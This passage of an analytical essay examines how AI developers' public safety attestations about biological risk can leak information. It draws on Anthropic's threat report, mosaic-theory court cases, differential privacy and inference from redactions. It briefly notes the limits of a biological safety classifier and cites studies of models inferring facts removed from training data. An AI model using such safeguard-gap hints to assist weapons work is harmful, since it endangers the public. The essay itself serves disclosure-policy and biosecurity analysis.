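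Amodei's spoken words differed slightly from his written testimony. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) quotes him as referring to certain steps in "bioweapons production". He probably meant the whole subject, since the written testimony also uses "production processes" that way, but a suspicious reader might conclude that he was placing the difficulty in the production stage. Authors who don't want to reveal which stage they mean have to watch for ordinary words that can also name a stage.

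### Anthropic's threat report of September 2026

Three years later, Anthropic published much more in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The biology section consists of five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

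Anthropic states that it is withholding the names of the research institutions, the countries, and "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved". The case studies themselves are less strict:

| Detail | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| People and institutions | No names, but some kinds of institution, such as a military research institute |
| Countries | No names, but several references to regions where Anthropic does not offer its service |
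| Biological agents | The agent, or the small group or family it belongs to, in three cases, and mostly broad classes in the other two |
| Research techniques | The aims and general approach, without laboratory instructions |
| AI models | Specific models in two cases, and only the general model families for the rest |
| Claude's help | The kind of research task, with a rough judgement of the uplift in one case |
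| Safeguards | What the biological classifier (an automatic filter) is meant to stop |

Press accounts disagree about whether Anthropic disclosed the biological agents. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz wrote that Anthropic had not disclosed the specific agents, but then named one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* contains the same contradiction. In *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, Leong (2026) mentioned agents from several cases and listed only the scientists and their institutions as withheld.

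Leong is right on this point, because the case studies name the agents. The confusion comes from Anthropic's own sentence. The company may have meant "specific" to refer to exact strains, which it does seem to have left out, but few readers would understand the word that way. It may also be that one person wrote the promise and another wrote the cases. Either way, an author who promises to withhold something needs to check the finished text against the promise.

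Anthropic says it withheld these details to protect the scientists, since identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. It does not mention information hazards. Protecting the scientists is a good reason to leave out their names and countries. It can also justify leaving out technical details, because only a few laboratories may be doing a particular experiment. It is a weaker reason to hide the general name of an agent that many laboratories study, which may be why the agents' names stayed in.

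One argument for including these details is that Anthropic is asking the public to accept that the projects were worrying, and an outside biologist can hardly assess that without knowing what the scientists were working on. The company also wanted to start a discussion with governments and other developers, and to its knowledge no private company had published evidence of this kind before. Volz reports that two outside experts, a former US defence official and a microbiologist, reviewed the report before its release.

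The argument against naming particular agents is that it draws public attention to them and gives defenders little they can use. In the part of the same report on cyberattacks and fraud, Anthropic lists web domains and network addresses, which other companies can block immediately. Defenders can't use an agent's name that way, and Anthropic had already shared findings privately with government authorities where it thought this appropriate.

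The five cases reveal less about where a bottleneck lies than their level of detail suggests. In one, Anthropic judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and planning studies. In another, a user had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour. These are stages of ordinary research, and most scientists already know that AI can help with them. The users also seem to have been trained researchers, several of them with laboratories or state funding, so the cases are poor evidence of which obstacle AI would remove for someone with neither.

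Anthropic's explanation of its classifier is more of a pointer. The company built the filter to keep novices from getting information about known weapons, and in two cases it let most of the work through by design. A hostile reader can infer that the filter was less likely to block some kinds of request. Anthropic needed this example of the filter's limits to argue that filters are not enough and that developers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. The example may be partly out of date for newer models, since Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 has safeguards covering a much wider range of research.

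### How the novice study justifies publication

Zhang and colleagues considered the hazard of their own paper more directly. Their study involved 57 novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On three of the four sets of tasks that experts had also attempted, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. The findings are getting old, because the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and they are not direct evidence about laboratory work, because the tasks were all digital.

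In their impact statement, the researchers acknowledge that the study documents a "barrier-lowering" attention hazard. People with little training who had assumed the work was beyond them might read the paper and reconsider. The researchers defend publication under a principle they call informed openness, arguing that concealing the result would leave governments and biosecurity specialists unaware of a fast-changing risk and delay better training, access controls and oversight. They also say they left out operational detail and focused on aggregated results.

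This is a strong defence of publishing the overall result, which policymakers need and which does not point to any step. It is less convincing for the scores on individual sets. The researchers aggregated over participants and questions, but not over fields, so readers can still see where the gains were largest. But a single overall figure would have hidden the set on which AI made no difference, along with the likely explanation, and other scientists would have found the study much harder to assess. Earlier publications had already compared AI models with experts on at least one of the same tests, so the breakdown probably added little hazard.

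The wording of another result may matter more to a hostile reader, although it has nothing to do with location. According to the paper's abstract, 89.6 per cent of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The body of the paper makes a weaker claim, that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. Not mentioning difficulty is different from reporting that there was little, so the abstract, which more people will read, makes the safeguards sound worse than the evidence shows.

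### One finding at three levels of detail

An invented example shows how much the level of detail can matter. A developer gives non-specialists benign proxy tasks for steps A to F, of which A, B and C form an early stage and the rest a late one. With M1, success at step B rises from 20 to 70 per cent, and nothing measurable changes at the other five. The developer could publish any of these sentences:

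- **Vague:** "M1 gives non-specialists significant help with at least one step that used to need an expert."
- **By stage:** "M1 gives non-specialists significant help with the early stage, steps A to C."
- **Exact:** "With M1, non-specialists' success at step B rose from 20 to 70 per cent. We measured no change at the other steps."

The table shows how many steps a reader would have to try, on average, before finding the right one. It assumes the reader expects only one step to have become easier and tries the likeliest first. One reader has no idea which step it is. The other, a specialist, already gives step B a 60 per cent probability and each of the others 8 per cent.

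| Published sentence | Reader with no idea | Specialist who suspects B |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| By stage | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Exact | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The exact sentence saves the uninformed reader 2.5 trials compared with the vague one, but saves the specialist only 1.2. Both readers also learn the size of the effect, which a group could use to judge whether it still needs an expert in step B. And they learn that M1 made no measurable difference at the other five steps, which might lead some groups to give up and help others decide whom to recruit.

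The exact sentence is also the most useful to everyone else. Other researchers could try to repeat the result, and companies that supply materials for step B could tighten their checks. The public learns from the vague sentence that M1 needs safeguards, but nobody outside the developer can tell whether it has chosen the right ones. A developer can give the exact version privately to the officials and companies who can act on it, much as Amodei offered to brief senators, but this would usually leave out independent scientists.

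The vague sentence also stays vague only as long as no other publication supplies the missing detail. If an outside evaluator later reports that M1 does not help with steps D, E and F, a reader can combine the two statements to work out the stage-by-stage version, which neither author chose to publish.

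## How do harmless statements become revealing together?

The mosaic effect occurs when people combine individually harmless pieces of information and can infer more from them together than separately. For example, a reader can use an evaluator's report to narrow down what a developer meant by a vague sentence about M1.

Harmless statements that become revealing together are a problem for anyone who publishes attestations, because an author usually reviews one draft at a time, while a hostile reader can study all the published statements together. American courts and security agencies have argued about this effect since the 1970s, mostly in disputes over what the government may keep secret. Statisticians have described it precisely for personal data.

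### How the mosaic entered secrecy law

In the 1970s, 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued American officials. They alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had collected their international messages without warrants. The court had to decide whether the agency must admit or deny this. The plaintiffs argued that a simple yes or no would reveal nothing about the agency's methods.

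In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), Judge Robb called that argument naive. Suppose a foreign organisation had written to several of the plaintiffs. If it learned which of their messages the NSA had and had not acquired, it could work out which circuits the agency monitored. Robb wrote that intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a cloak-and-dagger affair.

Robb's example is a proper inference, with a particular reader, a set of facts and a conclusion. But he applied a much looser rule, that courts owed the executive "utmost deference" when it claimed that a disclosure would expose military secrets. The lower court had ordered the government to answer about one of the two programmes because so much about it was already public, and Robb's court reversed that order too.

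The U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to names in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Between 1953 and 1966, the CIA's MKULTRA programme paid outside researchers to study ways of controlling human behaviour. At least 80 institutions and 185 researchers took part. When a lawyer and a doctor asked for the names, the CIA released those of the 59 institutions that had consented and withheld the other 21, along with the names of all the researchers. The Court agreed that someone familiar with the project could often deduce a researcher's identity from the institution, so it let the agency withhold "superficially innocuous information". It also noted that merely explaining why something is secret can inform a foreign agency, which is one reason refusals can be evidence.

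Another of the Court's examples is closer to an attestation. If the CIA subscribed to an obscure technical journal from Eastern Europe, its interest in the journal would be secret even though the journal itself was public. Similarly, a developer that mentions a field of biology may reveal something about its own worries without revealing anything about the field.

Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the outcome in *Sims* but not with the reasoning. He thought the majority had adopted the CIA's broad definition of an "intelligence source" and upset the balance Congress had struck between secrecy and the public's interest in information.

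The rules for classifying documents are more careful than the mosaic metaphor because they require an official to know what the combined items reveal that the separate items do not. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) describes the presidential order then in force. The order allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship had to meet the normal standards for secrecy, and the separate items could not already reveal it.

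According to the same guide, a court let the CIA withhold budget information because the information, combined with what was already public, would show adversaries too much about trends. Successive system cards can also reveal trends, as Anthropic's two statements about well-resourced attackers did.

### The FBI's test

According to a 1982 article by its director, William Webster, the FBI tested this effect in Operation Mosaic. The D.C. Circuit summarises his account in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019). Webster was concerned that people requesting government records under the Freedom of Information Act could combine innocuous-looking pages with records from another release, or with things they already knew. For example, a gang member who remembers who attended a meeting might need only a dull page about it to identify the informant. Webster thought the effect was perhaps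 greatest in the FBI's work on organised crime and foreign counterintelligence.

A real test of this would be useful because the courts had relied on examples and intuition, but the ruling gives no results from the FBI's test, Operation Mosaic. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary of *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018) describes the operation as a "research and public relations effort" of the mid-to-late 1970s. The FBI was campaigning for more secrecy and had an obvious interest in a dramatic result, so the test is weak evidence unless outsiders can see how the FBI ran it.

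Ryan Shapiro, a researcher and former MIT doctoral student, asked the FBI for a "mosaic study". One of the FBI's search logs listed 28 files as relevant or possibly relevant. The FBI then told him that no records met his request, because the files were about something else or it had destroyed them. An appeals court ruled that the FBI had not explained this well enough and sent the case back.

Shapiro could make his argument only because the FBI had given him the search log. FOIA Advisor (2017) reports that a judge in a related lawsuit had allowed the FBI to withhold such logs case by case, on the ground that a skilled requester might assemble them into a mosaic.

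### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known dispute about assembling unclassified information began in February 1979, when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, sent the US Department of Energy an article about the hydrogen bomb and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The author, freelance writer Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources. The department replied that the article contained secrets and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

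The government denied that everything in the article was public. It also argued that it could restrict even public information once somebody had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous enough.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the disputed parts. He thought that Morland had needed skill to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and to ask the right questions or guess correctly. Readers of the finished article would not need that skill. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and capable scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Bostrom made the same argument about search three decades later.

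Morland's side claimed that he had assembled the whole article from public sources, but Warren found that it also contained vital concepts that he could not find in the public realm. On Warren's view, the article was partly an ordinary disclosure of secrets, so the case is a less clear example of the mosaic effect than its reputation suggests.

A better example followed. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. After another letter on the subject reached the press, the government gave up, an appeals court cancelled the order, and *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979.

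The physicists mainly contributed by identifying which publicly available sources to read, which few other people would have known. The lawsuit also created an attention hazard, since far more people heard about the article than would otherwise have read that issue of the magazine.

### Three statements about step C

None of these cases measures the effect. In an invented example, a reader believes that an AI model, M1, makes one of five steps, A to E, much easier, and thinks each is equally likely to be the one. Then an evaluator names a set of tasks after a skill that step C requires, M1's developer announces a filter for step C, and a university that has been testing M1 advertises for a specialist in step C.

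Each of these statements is three times likelier if C is the step than if it isn't. For now, assume also that they are independent, meaning that if the reader already knew which step M1 helps with, one statement would tell him nothing about whether to expect the others. Then he can multiply the likelihood ratios. The prior odds on C are 1 to 4, and after all three statements they are

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4

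The table shows the result at each stage. If the reader tries C first and it is wrong, the right step is equally likely to be his second, third, fourth or fifth attempt, so he needs 3.5 attempts on average. If p is the probability that C is right, the average number of steps he tries is p + 3.5 × (1 − p).

| Statements he has read | Odds on C | Probability of C | Average number of steps tried |
|---|---|---|---|
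| None | 1 to 4 | 20% | 3.0 |
| One | 3 to 4 | 43% | 2.4 |
| Two | 9 to 4 | 69% | 1.8 |
| Three | 27 to 4 | 87% | 1.3 |

This reader would try C first after reading a single statement. The other statements don't change the order in which he tries the steps, but they might make him confident enough to spend money on C or recruit someone for it.

The mosaic effect is clearer for a reader with a different prior. Suppose he already suspects step D and gives it a probability of 50 per cent, with 12.5 per cent for each of the other four. After he reads one of the three statements, C rises to 30 per cent and D falls to 40 per cent, so he still starts with D. After two, C is at 56 per cent and D at 25 per cent, so he switches to C. A reviewer who checked each statement on its own would correctly conclude that it doesn't change which step this reader tries first, even though any two together do.

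Public statements can also support different conclusions. If a fourth organisation published something three times less likely if C is the step than if it isn't, the first reader's estimate would fall from 87 back to 69 per cent. A reader who collects every statement may therefore still not be certain of anything, as the disagreement over GPT-6.2 Astra shows.

### Statements that share a source

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the statements are independent, and they often aren't. Perhaps only the evaluator had a finding about step C, and it told the developer, which added a filter, and the university, which looked for a specialist. All three statements then come from the same finding, so a reader who has seen one of them should stay at 43 per cent after seeing the others.

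Suppose, as an intermediate case, that each of the two later statements has a 50 per cent chance of being just an echo and otherwise rests on separate tests. An organisation with its own tests publishes such a statement 60 per cent of the time if C is the step, and 20 per cent of the time if not. Once the first statement is out, the probability of the second is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if C is the step and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it isn't. The second and third statements therefore each have a likelihood ratio of only 1.33.

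| How the three statements are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of C | Average number of steps tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 27 | 87% | 1.3 |
| Each later one has a 50% chance of being an echo | 5.3 | 57% | 2.1 |
| Both later ones are echoes | 3 | 43% | 2.4 |

Outsiders may struggle to tell which row applies. Press coverage is easy to judge because several articles about one report are still one source. The New York Times and the Indian Express shared a contradiction about Anthropic's threat report, which was a fair sign that they had relied on the same sentence. It is harder to judge when a developer hires an expert and also adds a filter, because both may come from a single internal worry, which may have had nothing to do with a test result.

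A reader who mistakes repeated statements for independent evidence will be 87 per cent confident in C when he should be 43 per cent confident. He would try C first either way, but he may commit far more to it than the evidence justifies.

An author who repeats what is already public, in the same terms, gives a hostile reader very little new information, but independent confirmation can add a lot. Independent confirmation is also what the public most needs to trust a verdict, so anything that makes a set of attestations more convincing to customers and regulators also makes it more convincing to the hostile reader.

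### What statisticians know about repeated releases

Statistical agencies have a similar problem. They want to publish facts about groups without revealing facts about individuals, and they know outsiders will combine what they publish. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that gender, date of birth and postcode, none of which identifies anyone alone, together identify 87 per cent of Americans.

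Sometimes a reader can work out an undisclosed fact by subtraction. Suppose M1's developer writes that the model gives significant help with three of six steps. An evaluator that could not test step B reports significant help with two of the other five. If both used the same standard, M1 also gives significant help with B, although neither statement says so.

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that publishing only approximate figures fails to protect secret data if outsiders can get enough answers and the answers are accurate enough. For example, a database might hold one secret yes-or-no fact about each of 1,000 people. Anyone may ask how many people in a chosen group have a "yes", and the owner gives an answer that is wrong by up to 10. An attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for any set of 1,000 yes-or-no facts that could have produced all the answers.

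Any version he finds must be nearly correct. Some people may really have a "yes" but have a "no" in his version. The true count of "yes" in that group is the group's full size, and his count is zero. Both counts are within 10 of the answer he received, so the group has at most 20 people. By the same argument, he has wrongly given at most 20 others a "yes". He is therefore right about at least 960 of the 1,000 people, even though every answer he received may have been wrong.

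Nobody could ask about every possible group of 1,000 people, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that a feasible number of randomly chosen questions is enough when the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people.

Differential privacy, a later approach, puts a limit on what each release can reveal. The publisher adds carefully chosen random noise, so that changing one person's data can alter the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. The number ε is called the privacy loss. When the publisher makes several releases with fresh noise, the factors multiply, so the privacy losses add up:

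ε(total) = ε(1) + ε(2) + ε(3)

The three statements follow the same arithmetic. A factor of 3 corresponds to a privacy loss of about 1.1, so three such releases have a total loss of about 3.3, or a factor of 27. Copying or summarising a noisy result, like echoing a statement, adds no further loss, provided that nobody goes back to the original data.

The parallel is a good reason to count attestations together, but it is imperfect. An agency controls every release from its own database, so it can set a total limit and stop there. Nobody controls everything that people publish about M1, so the evaluator, the developer and the university could each stay within a limit of 3 and together leave the reader with 27 (3 × 3 × 3).

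A developer also can't add random noise to a safety verdict without sometimes misinforming the public. The closest developers come in practice is treating doubtful cases as if they had crossed the threshold.

Attestations are much safer than databases in one respect. Dinur and Nissim's attacker chooses his questions and gets thousands of accurate answers, while a reader of system cards gets a few vague answers to questions someone else chose. The reader also has to start collecting again when a new model replaces M1. Full reconstruction therefore seems unlikely, and the more realistic danger is the modest narrowing in the three-statement example.

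### Language models as assemblers

Piecing statements together is worthwhile only if it takes less time than the search it replaces. If each trial takes three weeks, as in the earlier example of a group testing M1 on one step at a time, the three statements about step C would together save about five weeks. If finding and understanding them took two months, the group would do better to start testing steps instead.

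Language models reduce that effort. Much of the work is clerical, such as finding every document that mentions a particular model, noting the date and version, comparing definitions, and checking whether two reports describe the same test. A language model with a search tool can do much of this in hours. It can also help recognise the relevant facts, which Warren thought required expertise.

People already compile such material openly, for good reasons. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) collected several developers' capability thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to help outsiders compare them and check whether a model has crossed one. For misuse risks, their method converts the different definitions into a common unit, expected harm. This is the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the chance of success and the harm done by each success. They judged the available evidence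 on biology too thin to support a number.

In principle, translating companies' thresholds into a common definition weakens a protection, because it lets readers of attestations compare one company's level with another's, which they can't do now. The loss seems small here, because the thresholds were already public and a common definition doesn't show what any model can do. Auditors and regulators gain considerably. The balance could be different for a compilation of detailed test results that also sorted them by step.

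A model might combine scattered facts during training as well as when it reads documents on request. If so, it could infer a dangerous fact from hints in other documents even after developers removed that fact from the training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested this concern. In one experiment, the researchers further trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without having the distances in its prompt or writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with complicated patterns.

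*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studied a related skill, inferring the best explanation of an observation from facts in earlier training. The researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, without examples of their replies. When the model was later given typical replies, it could correctly name at least one of the chatbots.

Both experiments used artificial puzzles with known answers and models that are now old, so they show that this kind of inference is possible but provide little evidence of how well current systems do it. They also have limited relevance to attestations, because a hostile reader can give a model the system cards directly instead of relying on what it absorbed in training.

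Making public statements easier to piece together probably helps an organised group most, because it has limited time but enough knowledge to check the result. A state programme already employs analysts, and a lone novice still could not judge the conclusions. A tool that gathers statements from the open web will find many copies of the same story, so it may well report them as independent confirmation.

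### Can a mosaic claim be wrong?

The strength of the mosaic idea also makes it easy to abuse. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, says it is uncontroversial that insignificant facts can become significant in combination, but controversial to use this as an argument for withholding information that the public would otherwise receive. He has also warned of "a concentration of information in government hands", as quoted in Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory*.

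In the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005, the legal scholar David Pozen accepted the theory as basically valid but argued that agencies were applying it in ways that nobody could falsify. If an official says that a document might be harmful in combination with something else but doesn't say what, no evidence could show that the official is wrong, and the same claim would justify withholding any document.

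After the attacks of September 2001, the US government closed certain immigration hearings to the public and the press, and a federal appeals court upheld the closure. According to Just Security, the court reasoned that evidence presented at a hearing could help terrorists avoid detection, and that evidence missing from a hearing could show them what investigators had not yet discovered. Both are possible, but if either the presence or the absence of a fact is enough to justify secrecy, no hearing could ever be considered safe to open.

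Under Bayes' rule, if a statement would make a reader more confident that M1 helps with step C, its absence must make him less confident, at least slightly. The statement and its absence therefore can't both be evidence that M1 helps with C.

The burden of proof in American law makes the problem worse. According to the U.S. Department of Justice guide, a requester who argues that information is already public must identify specific public information that appears to duplicate it. The agency can rely on a forecast of harm, and courts accept that such forecasts will always be somewhat speculative.

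A developer faces even less scrutiny, because it doesn't have to persuade a judge. It could cite the mosaic effect to leave out a result that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell.

An author who names the two documents that make a third one dangerous tells an attacker which ones to combine. This is a fair reason not to give a full explanation in public, but it doesn't justify withholding one from everyone. In *Halkin*, the judges read secret affidavits in private. That procedure was weak because the plaintiffs' lawyers could not see the affidavits, so nobody who knew the contents had an interest in arguing for disclosure. A developer that shows its reasoning to an independent reviewer should choose one who is willing to argue for publication.

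To show the reviewer that a new statement is revealing in combination with others, a claim must first identify, as under the compilation rule, the extra conclusion that a reader could draw from the whole but not from the parts. It must also list the other public documents involved and explain why they are independent of each other. It must describe the reader, including what he believed beforehand, since the same three statements change one reader's plan after the first and another's after the second. Finally, it must predict what he would do differently with the new statement than without it.

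The list of public documents needs particular care, because people who want to withhold something often don't know what is already public. The U.S. Department of Justice guide describes a case in which American officials fought all the way to the Supreme Court to keep a British government letter secret. The requester then revealed that he already had a later letter from a British consul on the same subject. The British government dropped its objection, and the officials released the first letter.

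In an invented example, an editor is given two reasons for cutting a sentence about M1. The first is that the sentence "could contribute to a mosaic", which is always true. The second is that it would be the third independent statement pointing to step C, after the developer's in March and the university's in May, and would raise the probability an organised group assigns to C from 69 to 87 per cent. According to the table, that would save the group about half a trial, or roughly ten days. The editor can weigh ten days against what the public would learn from the sentence. A reviewer can also discover that the second reason is wrong. For instance, if the sentence and the university's statement rest on the same test, publishing the sentence would save the group nothing.

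## What do redactions and silence tell a reader?

Readers can also draw conclusions from what nobody publishes. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, searched foreign scientific journals for work on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) recounts that he found nothing on the subject from Britain, the United States or Germany in two years. According to Scientific Russia's *Georgij Flerov*, scientists who used to write about it had published no new articles either. Flyorov concluded that other countries were secretly working on an atomic bomb and wrote to Stalin, arguing that the Soviet Union needed its own.

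The missing papers were weaker evidence than the story suggests, because wartime secrecy covered much more than bomb research. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history, describes how scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, and on anything else remotely military, once war broke out in September 1939. American physicists followed in June 1940, when Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send his committee papers on fission before printing them. The committee let the harmless ones through and held back the rest. The censorship was also public, since a wartime item in TIME reported that it applied to all American scientific publications. The same item said that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, which was arguably a better clue than the missing papers.

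Censorship could explain missing papers on fission, but physicists who stopped publishing altogether had probably moved to other work. Flyorov could infer only that other countries were interested, not how far they had got. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that he later joined a Soviet mission to Germany, which found that the German project had not advanced very far. His letter may not have mattered much. Linda Hall Library credits it with prompting the Soviet programme, but the museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it.

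Flyorov's reasoning is a good example of an inference from silence but a poor argument against keeping secrets. Weart shows that the withheld results were valuable. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and a colleague at Columbia University measured a property of carbon that mattered for building reactors, and Fermi reluctantly kept the result secret. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to a much scarcer material. A year earlier, a French team had published a finding about fission although other physicists had asked it to wait. That publication prompted official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union, so on this record publication alerted more governments than silence did.

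### When a refusal gives the answer

Research on databases provides an exact version of Flyorov's problem. Suppose a database holds three secret numbers, a, b and c. Its owner answers questions about groups of these numbers, but refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of them exactly. Someone asks for the largest of the three, and the owner answers 5. The same person then asks for the larger of a and b.

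If either a or b is 5, the owner can safely answer "5", because c could still be any number up to 5. If a and b are both below 5, then c must be 5, and a truthful answer would reveal that, so the owner refuses. But the person asking knows the owner's rule, so he can infer from the refusal that c is 5.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a way to avoid this. The owner must decide whether to refuse based only on the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the other person already knows. That person could therefore have predicted, or "simulated", the refusal, so he learns nothing from it. In the example, the owner would refuse to give the larger of a and b whatever the numbers were, because some possible values would expose c. The drawback is that the owner also refuses when the answer would have been harmless.

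The same researchers published a longer version, *Denials leak information*, in 2013, and the problem now appears in university teaching. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes the method as provably safe and lists adding random noise as an alternative. Government agencies that "neither confirm nor deny" use a cruder form of the same idea.

Like the first database owner, a developer that publishes its safe findings and withholds its dangerous ones follows a result-dependent rule, meaning that what it withholds depends on what it finds. Under a result-independent rule, the developer withholds the same things whatever it finds, so a reader cannot infer the finding from the omission.

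### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The best-known guidance on what to publish about biological tests of AI depends partly on the results. In its March 2025 reporting tiers, the Frontier Model Forum sorts 18 kinds of information by who should see them and marks eight that may change tier depending on the result.

| Tier | Who may see it | Unmarked | Marked as dependent on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
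| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific domain, general evaluation methods, methods for public benchmarks, profile of participants, results on public benchmarks, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Detailed evaluation methods | Full threat models, detailed analysis of results, general account of model enhancements |
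| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding against the risks, such as the developer | Training data, private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities of a model |

A threat model describes who might cause harm and how. Model enhancements are methods, such as extra training or added software, that evaluators use to get the best performance out of a model. There are actually closer to ten kinds of detail whose disclosure depends on the results, because footnotes let evaluators be vaguer about the branch of biology and the participants if the results are sensitive.

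Each of these exceptions is sensible by itself, but the Forum has published the rule, so a hostile reader knows what a complete report contains. If a report gives its research question, participants and limitations but leaves out the model's name, that reader can suspect the name was withheld because of the result. Omitting the marked items in the first tier reveals the most, because the public expects to see them. Hardly anyone expects a developer to publish a full threat model, so its absence is uninformative.

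The advice on naming models is also inconsistent. The Forum recommends naming a model that is already public, even though this may increase the hazard, because outside security experts can then help reduce the problem. Later it recommends withholding the name if the model has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. An evaluator who finds such a vulnerability in a public model could follow either passage, so a missing name is slightly harder to interpret.

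The Forum allows evaluators to share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. A preset delay reveals less than a delay until the fix if it applies to every report, including those with nothing to fix. Otherwise, readers can tell from the delay which reports found a vulnerability.

The Forum also reports that some experts want developers to be more open about everything when they claim that a model lacks a capability. These experts reason that there is less to hide, because the evaluator has looked for the dangerous ability and not found it, and that outsiders need the details to test a reassuring claim. When a model crosses a threshold, researchers might publish little more than the overall level of risk. Both approaches are reasonable, but together they would let a reader guess the result from the length of the report.

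### How much a gap gives away

A guess that a withheld finding is dangerous is stronger when the developer rarely withholds safe ones. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a test of M1 produced a dangerous finding, and knows that the developer always withholds such findings. The developer also withholds 10 per cent of its safe findings, perhaps on a lawyer's advice or to keep a test set private.

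Out of 100 such reports, 20 would contain dangerous findings, and all 20 would have a gap. Of the 80 safe ones, eight would have a gap. The reader therefore faces 28 reports with gaps, of which 20 are dangerous, and 20/28 is 71 per cent. Changing the developer's habit changes the answer:

| Share of safe findings withheld | Likelihood ratio of a gap | Probability of a dangerous finding, given a gap | Safe findings the public loses, per 100 reports |
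|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 71% | 8 |
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 40 |
| All | 1 | 20% | 80 |

In the last row, a reader learns nothing from the gap because every report has one, as under a fixed template. But the public then sees none of the 80 reassuring results. In the other rows, a report without a gap is also informative, because the reader can be sure that the finding was safe. He can then cross M1 off his list and spend his time on M2.

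A developer can leave a reader's plan unchanged without going as far as the last row. Suppose the reader gives M2 a 40 per cent chance of being useful and would take a dangerous finding about M1 to mean that M1 is useful. He initially gives M1 a 20 per cent chance, so he prefers M2. If the developer withholds 10 per cent of safe findings, a gap in the M1 report makes him switch to M1. If it withholds half of them, the gap raises M1 to only 33 per cent and he stays with M2. He is indifferent when the developer withholds 30 of the 80 safe findings, since 20/(20 + 30) is 40 per cent. A reader with a less promising M2 would switch at a lower probability, so no single rate of withholding protects against every reader.

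Outsiders have to estimate a developer's habit from its record. A company that has published the same table for five models and omits it for the sixth appears to fit the top row, whatever its reason. A company whose reports have always been patchy appears closer to the third row, which unfortunately rewards it for being unhelpful. A new, stricter policy can also cause false alarms. Readers who don't know about the change will judge the first gap by the old habit, so it helps to announce the policy before anyone knows the results it will cover.

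### When the verdict is public anyway

These calculations apply when the gap hides the verdict, but in an attestation the developer states the verdict openly. If the developer writes that M1 crosses its threshold, a reader learns nothing more by inferring from the blank pages that the finding was bad. The short report that the Forum suggests after a model crosses a threshold is harmless in this respect, provided it states the level of risk.

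The exception is a gap whose position shows what the developer found. Suppose a developer announces that M1 crosses the threshold because it makes one of six steps, A to F, much easier, and its report has a section on each step. If the developer blacks out only the section on step B, it has in effect published the exact finding. If it also blacks out two harmless sections, the reader has three candidates and needs two trials on average to find the right one. If it blacks out all six, the average is back to 3.5 trials.

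The contents list of the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on the company's levels of protection and one on the security of model weights. A reader might guess from its neighbours that the missing appendix concerns safeguards, though it could be about something else. The report openly rates the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. The missing appendix is therefore a poor clue to what the company concluded about biology, although its absence may frustrate anyone trying to check the conclusion.

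### Why silence looks like bad news

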